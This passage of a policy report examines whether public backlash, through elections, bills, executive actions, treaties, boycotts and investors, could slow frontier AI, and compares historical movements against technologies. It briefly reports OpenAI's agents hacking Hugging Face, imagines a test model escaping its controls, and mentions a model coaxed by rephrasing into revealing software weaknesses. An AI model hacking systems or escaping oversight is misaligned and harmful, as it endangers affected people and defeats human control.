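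Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier representative.

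After that it mostly avoided close contests. Only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The largest exception was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

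A much larger figure in the press, $250 million, includes cryptocurrency money as well as AI money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, and the side these industries backed had lost nine. Crypto accounted for [$170 million of the total]. The biggest loss, in Ohio, was a crypto project, so the result is better evidence of Republicans' bad year than of voters' views of AI.

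Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election losses show that the industry can't easily buy protection from a hostile public. But it can prevent a ban without winning elections, because in Congress it only has to help one side block a bill.

### Bills in Congress

The most far-reaching proposal is Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York presented it in March as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from his Senate office.

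| Proposal | Sponsor | What would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Building and upgrading AI data centres | In committee |
| Moratorium on data centres | Josh Hawley (Republican) | Building data centres | Call to fellow senators in November 2026 |
| Ban on superintelligence and pause in AI development | Sanders | Development of more capable AI | Promised in September 2026 |
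| GRID Act | Hawley, Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Grid connections for new data centres of 20 MW or more | Introduced in February 2026 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Jon Husted (Republican) | Nothing | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |

The U.S. Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed further laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres have the consent of surrounding communities and don't raise anyone's electricity bill or harm the environment.

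The bill's opening pages quote both of the Future of Life Institute's open letters, along with Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on slowing down if others do. But the bill doesn't forbid training runs, so a company could start one on machines it already had the day after the bill became law.

The bill would still restrict frontier development far more than any state's measure. Its ban on upgrades would stop companies from replacing old chips with better ones. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever the site's size, so a converted bitcoin mine would probably count. If the bill did freeze computing power, it would cause the delay of 20 months or more estimated earlier.

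Companies could try to build abroad instead. To prevent this, the bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would have such laws at first, so American allies would lose access to American chips, and Chinese chipmakers would gain customers.

Ending the moratorium could be harder than starting it. Congress would have to pass a new law, and 41 of the 100 senators can normally block one. A company could never prove that AI will not displace workers, so opponents would always have a reason to keep the moratorium.

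The bill, S. 4214 (U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)), is with the Senate commerce committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4214 (119th) Congressional Activities*. On the day it was introduced, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)).

Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January. They will have more help, as Edwards reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, supports a moratorium on data centres. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a similar bill in the new Congress but told Edwards it was unclear how far it would get.

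### Sixty votes, then a veto

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his fellow Republican senators to act on data centres in the six weeks before they lost their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) examined which colleagues might join him. Roger Marshall of Kansas had said he would "certainly support" local moratoria on data centres, and Jon Husted of Ohio had written a bill to make technology companies pay for the power they need. But Husted lost his election, and Marshall's seat went to a Democrat. Their successors may well be tougher on data centres, but Hawley will have fewer Republican partners.

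A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority delay a vote indefinitely. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats before the election. If they gained seven and lost none, they will have 54. They would then need six Republican votes to pass a moratorium. Overriding a veto would take 13 Republican votes in the Senate and two-thirds of the House. This assumes every Democrat would support the moratorium, which is doubtful. Matt Hasan, an economist Newsweek interviewed, distinguishes a coalition that wants accountability from one that is prepared to stop construction nationally.

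Trump rejects a slowdown in AI development and has championed data centres. He might sign a milder law, since he said he would have signed Husted's bill. That bill passed the House, but one Democratic senator blocked it for not going far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). According to Edwards, it would only have required states to consider standards for dividing up electricity costs, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called it "toothless". Both parties wanted to be seen protecting households from data centres' electricity costs, but they still failed to pass a law.

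The new Congress will therefore probably concentrate on costs. One Democratic proposal, the GRID Savings Act, would make data centres that need 150 MW or more pay for the grid upgrades they cause. A rich developer could comply and keep training. The industry seems to prefer this outcome. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to communities near its data centres and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds".

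### What states have passed

Three states have enacted laws aimed at frontier developers. None of them stops a company from training a model.

| Law | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
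| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

Governors have vetoed or weakened stronger bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature put a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to SB 53 before she signed it. Maine's governor vetoed the moratorium on data centres. Governors answer for jobs and tax revenue statewide, which may explain why they veto or weaken bills that legislators pass comfortably.

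The industry is trying to remove even these laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's backers want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Congress has resisted so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

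This dispute matters less for frontier training than it seems to, because if California banned large training runs, a company could keep its offices in San Francisco and train in Texas. State laws matter more as examples for Congress to follow and as something to negotiate with. Democrats could offer to override them in return for strict federal rules, and the industry might accept.

### Courts and enforcement

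A national moratorium on data centres would probably survive in court. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A moratorium with no end date, like Sanders's, would give developers a better case.

Companies could fight a ban on training as a restriction on speech. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But judges are more tolerant of laws that don't single out particular ideas, such as a limit on the number of calculations. The companies would have a weak case but could ask a judge to suspend the ban while they argued it.

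The ban would be harder to enforce than to defend. Inspectors can measure computation more easily than a model's abilities, so legislators tend to set a computation threshold. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A ban set at that level would have allowed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. By then, roughly 900 of Nvidia's H100 chips could train it in 90 days, using little more than a megawatt of electricity. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover such models, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the law.

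### After a disaster

Congress can move quickly when it is frightened. Within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. The Senate vote was 98–1. Officials had wanted many of those powers for years, so much of the text was ready.

A disaster that people blamed on AI could have the same effect. Voters who had never ranked AI among their concerns would start to care about it, and legislators would look for an existing bill, such as Sanders's. This is a good reason for campaigners to write bills that cannot pass now, and for companies to worry about them. In June, Giansiracusa estimated the chance of a slowdown at zero, which does not allow for such an event.

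The response would depend on what had happened and who was in charge. If a model a company was still testing escaped its controls and caused a long power cut, a pause in training would be an obvious answer. If criminals caused the power cut with a model anyone can download, Congress might restrict the release of such models instead. If the attackers were Chinese, many legislators would want American companies to go faster.

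Smaller incidents have not led Congress to pass a moratorium on training. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Hawley opened an investigation and pressed experts at a Senate hearing on who is liable "when AI goes rogue", Newsweek reports.

### What Washington did to Anthropic

The government acted against Anthropic several times in 2026 without any new law.

In February Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court in Washington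 upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reports.

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was taking offline its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. According to press accounts, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found that they could get Fable to reveal weaknesses in software by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House.

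Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said competitors' models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter saying that finding such weaknesses is a normal ability of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government reached its decision. The controls had ended by October. That month, Anthropic listed their possible return as a risk in its prospectus, along with a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for checking models before release (Stanciuc).

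Public demand did not drive either order. The February order punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with AI, and worried voters were not asking for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The June order began with a report from a business partner that also sells competing models. No campaign had asked for either order, and neither stopped Anthropic from training.

Still, the executive branch can act faster than Congress, which would need months to pass a moratorium even with strong support. The Commerce Department's June order made Anthropic withdraw its best products over a weekend. The department could also disrupt training by applying American export rules to models in development. Those rules count giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so laboratories would have to deny many of their own researchers access to the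 models.

A president could therefore slow or stop frontier development at one company, and perhaps at all of them, at least until the courts intervened. Trump has shown no wish to do so. His successor could use the same powers in 2029, and public opinion may matter more in choosing that person than in passing a bill. The analyst David Linthicum, whom Roytburg quotes, expects such disputes to flare up repeatedly and then subside, but thinks they have a chilling effect, since another company might hesitate to release a model that it could lose overnight.

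### If only America stopped

An American halt would delay progress beyond today's most capable models by roughly the length of the American lead. If the best Chinese laboratory were eight months behind, it would reach the present frontier in eight months and then pass it. It might take longer because it could no longer learn from new American models, or because the United States had cut off its supply of chips. It might take less time because some of the researchers who lost their jobs in California would move abroad.

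China's government has dismissed American executives' warnings and shows little sign of wanting to stop frontier training. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but the plan emphasised sharing the technology with poorer countries more than restraining it. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would have to give up a great deal to pause frontier training, whereas the nuclear agreement did not require either to give up anything it wanted.

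People who think a treaty is possible argue that China's leaders also have reason to fear AI that could escape the Communist Party's authority, whoever built it. Sceptics answer that each government might share this fear and still expect the other to cheat. Inspection is the central problem in both arguments, because a government that could see the other side's training runs would not have to trust its promises.

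### What inspectors would need to see

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would check that those records could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a secret cluster from missing chips.

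The last step is easier than it sounds because a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But millions of chips are already in use around the world, and China is building its own chip industry. An agreement signed in 2030 would have to account for many more chips than one signed today.

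Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further in 2025 and drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 of those chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so anyone trying to break the ban much faster would have to hide a far larger cluster.

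Better algorithms would also erode this limit. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes more than 2 × 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into more efficient training too. This is the hardest part of their plan to accept or enforce. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but to stop researchers from working out better algorithms on paper, a government would have to watch what scientists read and write.

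Arms control is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, and for most of a decade they did. But missiles are easier to track than AI models, because they are large and cannot be copied like software. The treaty also depended on workable relations between the two governments. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

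## Could AI companies lose customers, staff or capital to the backlash?

Customers, employees and investors can withhold revenue, labor and capital from AI companies without waiting for Congress or a treaty. So far the companies have lost very little of these to the backlash. The largest boycott, of OpenAI's ChatGPT in early 2026, probably cost the company less than 2% of its yearly revenue, and many of those who left apparently moved to Anthropic's Claude. In September OpenAI postponed its share sale and gave safety as the reason, but within days it was discussing private funding, and it has since released a new flagship model.

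### The boycott of ChatGPT

Activists started the QuitGPT campaign in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, they objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to the company's government contracts. They wanted to punish OpenAI, not to halt frontier development.

The campaign took off at the end of February, when OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract after Anthropic had refused the military's terms. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times the earlier rate. New downloads fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, according to Sensor Tower data in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Claude rose from outside the top 100 to first place in the US App Store.

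The boycotters won a concession. Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the deal and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) values the contract at $200 million, less than 1% of the revenue OpenAI was aiming for that year, so OpenAI risked little revenue by changing it to calm customers.

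QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures, and ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calculates the loss if 10 million users left. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, or about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target for 2026 (Alberto gives 0.33%, which is slightly too low).

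People who join a boycott may be more likely to pay than the average user. But even if all 2.5 million signatories had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the lost revenue would have been only 2% of OpenAI's target. The true loss is probably much lower. As a commenter noticed in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, the campaign seems to count everyone who ticks any box on its website, and only one box says "I cancelled my subscription".

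Alberto also takes a threshold from a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a determined minority could overturn a group's habit once it made up 25% of the members. For ChatGPT, that would mean 225 million people. As Alberto concedes, the threshold may be far too high for an app that people can replace in a minute, since the experiment used groups of 20 people playing a coordination game.

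OpenAI's later sales show no obvious damage from the boycott. The youth-led campaign was still urging users to delete ChatGPT in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). Yet OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It might have grown faster without the boycott.

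ChatGPT was already losing market share for other reasons. Its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69% to 45% in the year before the boycott spread. Grok's rose from under 2% to 15%, which does not suggest that most people choose a chatbot for its maker's ethics.

OpenAI has also given in to customers who wanted to keep a product. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users protested. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired the model for good the following February, with about two weeks' notice. Both concessions were quick and inexpensive, and the one over GPT-4o lasted only six months.

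### Changing supplier or giving up AI

A boycott of one company moves business to its rivals, and QuitGPT's supporters encouraged this. A Guardian article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) told readers to cancel their subscriptions and "then try an alternative". The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of the campaign, argued that boycotts work when they have a narrow target and people have good alternatives. This strategy makes sense for punishing OpenAI but does nothing to slow AI, because the alternative is another frontier developer, which can spend the money on its own training runs.

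The Pentagon dispute led the military to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI and consumers to switch the other way. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the rush to Claude as a sign that Anthropic's principles and commercial interests may be more compatible than its critics assumed. If so, customers can reward a company for refusing certain work, but doing so also helps it grow.

Only a boycott of every developer could reduce the money available for frontier development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one on 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accuses the leading laboratories of doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent, although he does not worry much about extinction. Joining his boycott would be much harder than joining QuitGPT, because people would have to give up chatbots altogether, and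 employees often cannot refuse software that their employer has chosen.

OpenAI's sales stopped growing soon after Marcus's appeal, but press reports give other causes. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, mentions a poor reception for GPT-6.2 and strong competition from Anthropic and Google. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that existing customers had not increased their spending. Competition and cautious customers can explain the lack of growth in October, before GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November.

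### Schools and businesses

School bans put pressure on the whole industry because pupils cannot switch to another company's chatbot. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, 2026) reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium on use by all students. Neither district can stop pupils from using a chatbot at home. If the two bans covered a million students who would each otherwise have paid $20 a month, AI companies would together lose $240 million a year. However, most children would probably have used a free version.

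Anthropic earns much more from businesses than from ordinary users, and businesses complain mainly about the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Correcting that mistake would cost Anthropic about four times what OpenAI would lose in a year if 10 million ordinary users left.

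| Event | Loss per year | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million people leave ChatGPT, 5% of them paying (hypothetical) | $120 million | 0.4% of OpenAI's 2026 target |
| 2.5 million people cancel a $20 subscription (hypothetical) | $600 million | 2% of OpenAI's 2026 target |
| A million students stop paying $20 a month (hypothetical) | $240 million | 0.5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November |
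| OpenAI misses its own sales plan (November 2026) | $12.5 billion, if it continued for a year | 20% of the plan |

Companies that find Claude too expensive can move to cheaper models, including ones they can download and run themselves. This could eventually slow frontier development, because the leading developers need high prices to pay for training. But these customers would be leaving over price, not because they had turned against AI.

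### Staff who leave

Resignations over safety have drawn far more attention than the boycotts, but there is little sign that they have slowed anyone's research. Coxon was one researcher among thousands of employees. When Forlini and Landymore explain OpenAI's weak autumn, they mention its model and customers but not a shortage of researchers.

The 546 Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July made up nearly a tenth of the staff. If they all resigned at once, the damage would depend on who they were, since a few dozen people with experience of the largest training runs may be harder to replace than hundreds of others. But the signatories asked the government to act and stayed in their jobs. Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code, which probably makes the company less vulnerable to a walkout by programmers than it was a few years ago.

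Researchers who leave one developer often strengthen another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Their departure added a frontier developer, which now has higher revenue than OpenAI. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both.

Some researchers who fear the technology join AI companies rather than leave them. In September Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In a letter quoted by Barmann, he wrote of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He added that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director may have more influence over a dangerous project than a former employee, but his presence may also reassure people who would otherwise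 have left.

Staff could slow the whole field only if researchers at several companies refused the same work at the same time. The July statement shows that they can organise across companies, but not that they would give up their salaries or shares.

### OpenAI's postponed share sale

On 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned, Altman told Fortune that concerns about safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also linked the timing to "what the moment is like in society with this technology". If those were the only reasons, the backlash had delayed one of the largest share sales in history.

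Public alarm may have settled OpenAI's decision to delay its IPO to 2027, but there are good reasons to think the company was already close to making it. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, before its agents hacked Hugging Face and before Coxon's post. SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO and then tumbled, and the Iran war had unsettled the markets. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, calls the safety fears valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns.

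OpenAI kept looking for money, and within days reports appeared of talks with investors who had offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). One person familiar with the talks said the extra money could let the company delay its listing by one or two quarters.

OpenAI has struggled to raise capital in its private round. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when investors showed too little interest, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports. It had secured about $11 billion by early November and was still trying to raise the rest in December. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients were interested.

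Investors objected to OpenAI's valuation and its need for cash, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on the Financial Times. They were being asked to invest at a price 71% above OpenAI's previous valuation of $730 billion. Nothing in the article suggests that they feared protesters or a ban.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, so the missing $9 billion would cover about ten weeks. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the same rate.

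There is little sign that OpenAI's research slowed. That week in September, Altman told employees that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and he told Fortune that it had discussed pauses at new levels of capability. Two months later it released GPT-6.2, and by then it had raised its forecast for cash use in 2026. Much of that money pays for serving customers, so the forecast alone cannot rule out a slowdown in research.

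Anthropic completed a record share sale in November, although Barmann had predicted in September that it would probably postpone its IPO too. By 4 December, its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. Wedbush, an investment firm, expects a letter by Amodei on frontier safety to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or compute needs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

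### If investors turned against the whole industry

Between March and November 2026, investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI and bought $75 billion of shares in SpaceX's IPO and $81 billion in Anthropic's. The total is about $278 billion, though SpaceX will spend part of what it raised on rockets and satellites. Investors who avoided AI on principle were evidently too few to prevent the companies from raising these sums.

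If enough customers or investors withdrew, some developers would suffer much more than others. In the third quarter OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, by its adjusted figures, so without new investment it would have to cut its spending by more than half once its reserves ran out. Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. It could almost pay its current costs from sales, though not the much larger compute bills it has agreed to pay later. Google could continue the longest, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and could keep training models even if every subscriber to its chatbot cancelled.

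Trouble at one developer can still spread to others through their suppliers. On 4 December, after the news of OpenAI's flat sales, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, partly because of a Senate hearing with its chief executive the day before. If lenders and shareholders stopped financing companies like CoreWeave, every developer that rents from them would have fewer chips for research. Disappointing profits could cause such a shortage even if the public had no objection to AI.

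## Have popular movements stopped technologies before?

Popular movements have stopped technologies before, but nearly always in one country, state or city while other places carried on. Austrians voted in 1978 never to switch on a nuclear plant that was ready to run, and campaigners kept genetically modified crops out of almost all European fields. Successful campaigns usually opposed a technology that people could easily do without and that a single authority could block. Nuclear plants share some of these features with data centres but have little in common with frontier models.

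### Nuclear power in Austria and Germany

In 1978, Austrian voters stopped the country's first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, after it had been built. Opponents objected partly because nobody had found a place for its waste. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, called a referendum for 5 November, and 50.5% voted against it, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted No to get rid of him. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant has never run.

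Austria had already spent the money to build the plant, so construction costs cannot explain this result. But the country could give up the plant fairly easily, because it had plenty of hydropower and could import electricity, some of it from nuclear plants across the border.

German anti-nuclear campaigners needed much longer. In 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, which the blogger Devanney calls the first protest against nuclear power as such. The reactor was never built, and the Green party later grew out of protests like this one. Harrison (2023) describes what followed in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision and let the plants run longer, which would have earned their owners about €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima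 disaster in Japan in March 2011, there were huge protests and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. She changed course, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy expensive.

Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Germany closing its nuclear reactors by 10 to 30 percentage points. His figures are rough guesses because he spent only a few hours on each case, and he has taken part in AI protests himself. He also wrongly writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power. It ran four plants before voters turned against them in a 1987 referendum.

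### Nuclear power in the United States

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies went three decades without applying to build new nuclear plants, until 2007, according to Saul's *The Renewed Interest in New Nuclear Construction in the United States*. Reason blames the gap on the antinuclear movement of the 1970s and presents the movement's success as a warning about AI. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the reactor fleet.

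The dates fit neither account well. Hultman and Koomey point out in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40% of the reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. By the end of September 1974, they had put off 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to an account of the industry quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

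Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, doubling every ten years, and utilities ordered plants to match. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3% a year, a rate at which it would take 23 years to double. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, calculates that in 1975 utilities had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak times, compared with their usual target of 15% to 20%. Interest rates then climbed to around 20%, which made it much more expensive to borrow for plants that take many years to build. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Koomey concludes that these and other problems, including the industry's loss of credibility, together mattered more than Three Mile Island.

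*Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays*, a 1980 report by government auditors at GAO, also listed several causes: slower demand, difficulty raising money, slow regulation, construction problems, and doubts about whether the public would accept nuclear power. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear plant cancellations* likewise cited demand, finance and regulation. By the end of the decade, GAO cited both higher costs and strong public opposition as reasons not to order a reactor.

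Cost and protest are hard to separate, because protest can raise costs. Opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire became experts in regulatory law, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. They could also sue over a wide range of environmental effects, according to Good Energy Collective, a policy group. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 15% would owe another $150 million in interest for each year of delay. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that state and local political conditions in the United States were correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants but not coal plants, which suggests that politics mattered as well as cost.

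Protesters probably completed the decline of a US nuclear power industry that was already in trouble, but they mostly affected new plants. At the end of 1988, the United States had 110 licensed reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the number of operating reactors worldwide grew slightly, from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019.

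### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Campaigners wanted genetically modified (GM) crops out of European fields and shops. The crops arrived in 1996, the year of Britain's mad cow disease scare, and news of Dolly the cloned sheep followed a few months later. Although neither event involved GM crops, press coverage of the crops became much more hostile. In Britain, opposition to GM crops rose from 33% to 51% in three years.

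Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops could pressure both shops and governments. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999. In the European Union (EU), national governments had a say in approving each new crop, and in June 1999 five of them announced they would block approvals. The EU approved no new GM crops from 1998 until 2004, by which time the United States had complained to the World Trade Organization. The end of this unofficial moratorium made little difference to what farmers grew. In 2023, Harrison wrote that Europe grew only one GM crop and accounted for 0.05% of the world's total.

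Public opposition was probably the main cause of the GM moratorium, since the industry was keen to sell. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. Harrison thinks protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. But shoppers gave up almost nothing, because ordinary maize tasted the same and cost about the same. Farmers in North and South America still planted GM crops on a huge scale, and European livestock ate imported GM soya.

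### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

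When Harvard University planned a higher-security laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, objected. The city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. A board of local citizens, most of them with no scientific training, heard evidence and recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977, about seven months after the first vote. Biologists elsewhere had continued their research during the moratorium, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

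The council acted because residents and some scientists were worried, not because of cost, and it had the power to regulate the city's laboratories. The board could finish in months because it only had to judge whether specific precautions were good enough for specific experiments. A similar board for frontier AI would not know which precautions to ask for.

Writers on AI draw different lessons from Asilomar. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues treat it as evidence that scientists may accept bans on research when they are not sure they can contain a new threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) emphasises how much research the rules allowed. It cites the biologist Paul Berg, who wrote in 2008 that 33 years of experiments had produced no reported harm to public health. Both are right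 about the history, but the biologists gave up little by waiting, since few of them worked for companies and they had no billion-dollar contracts to honour.

### Fracking

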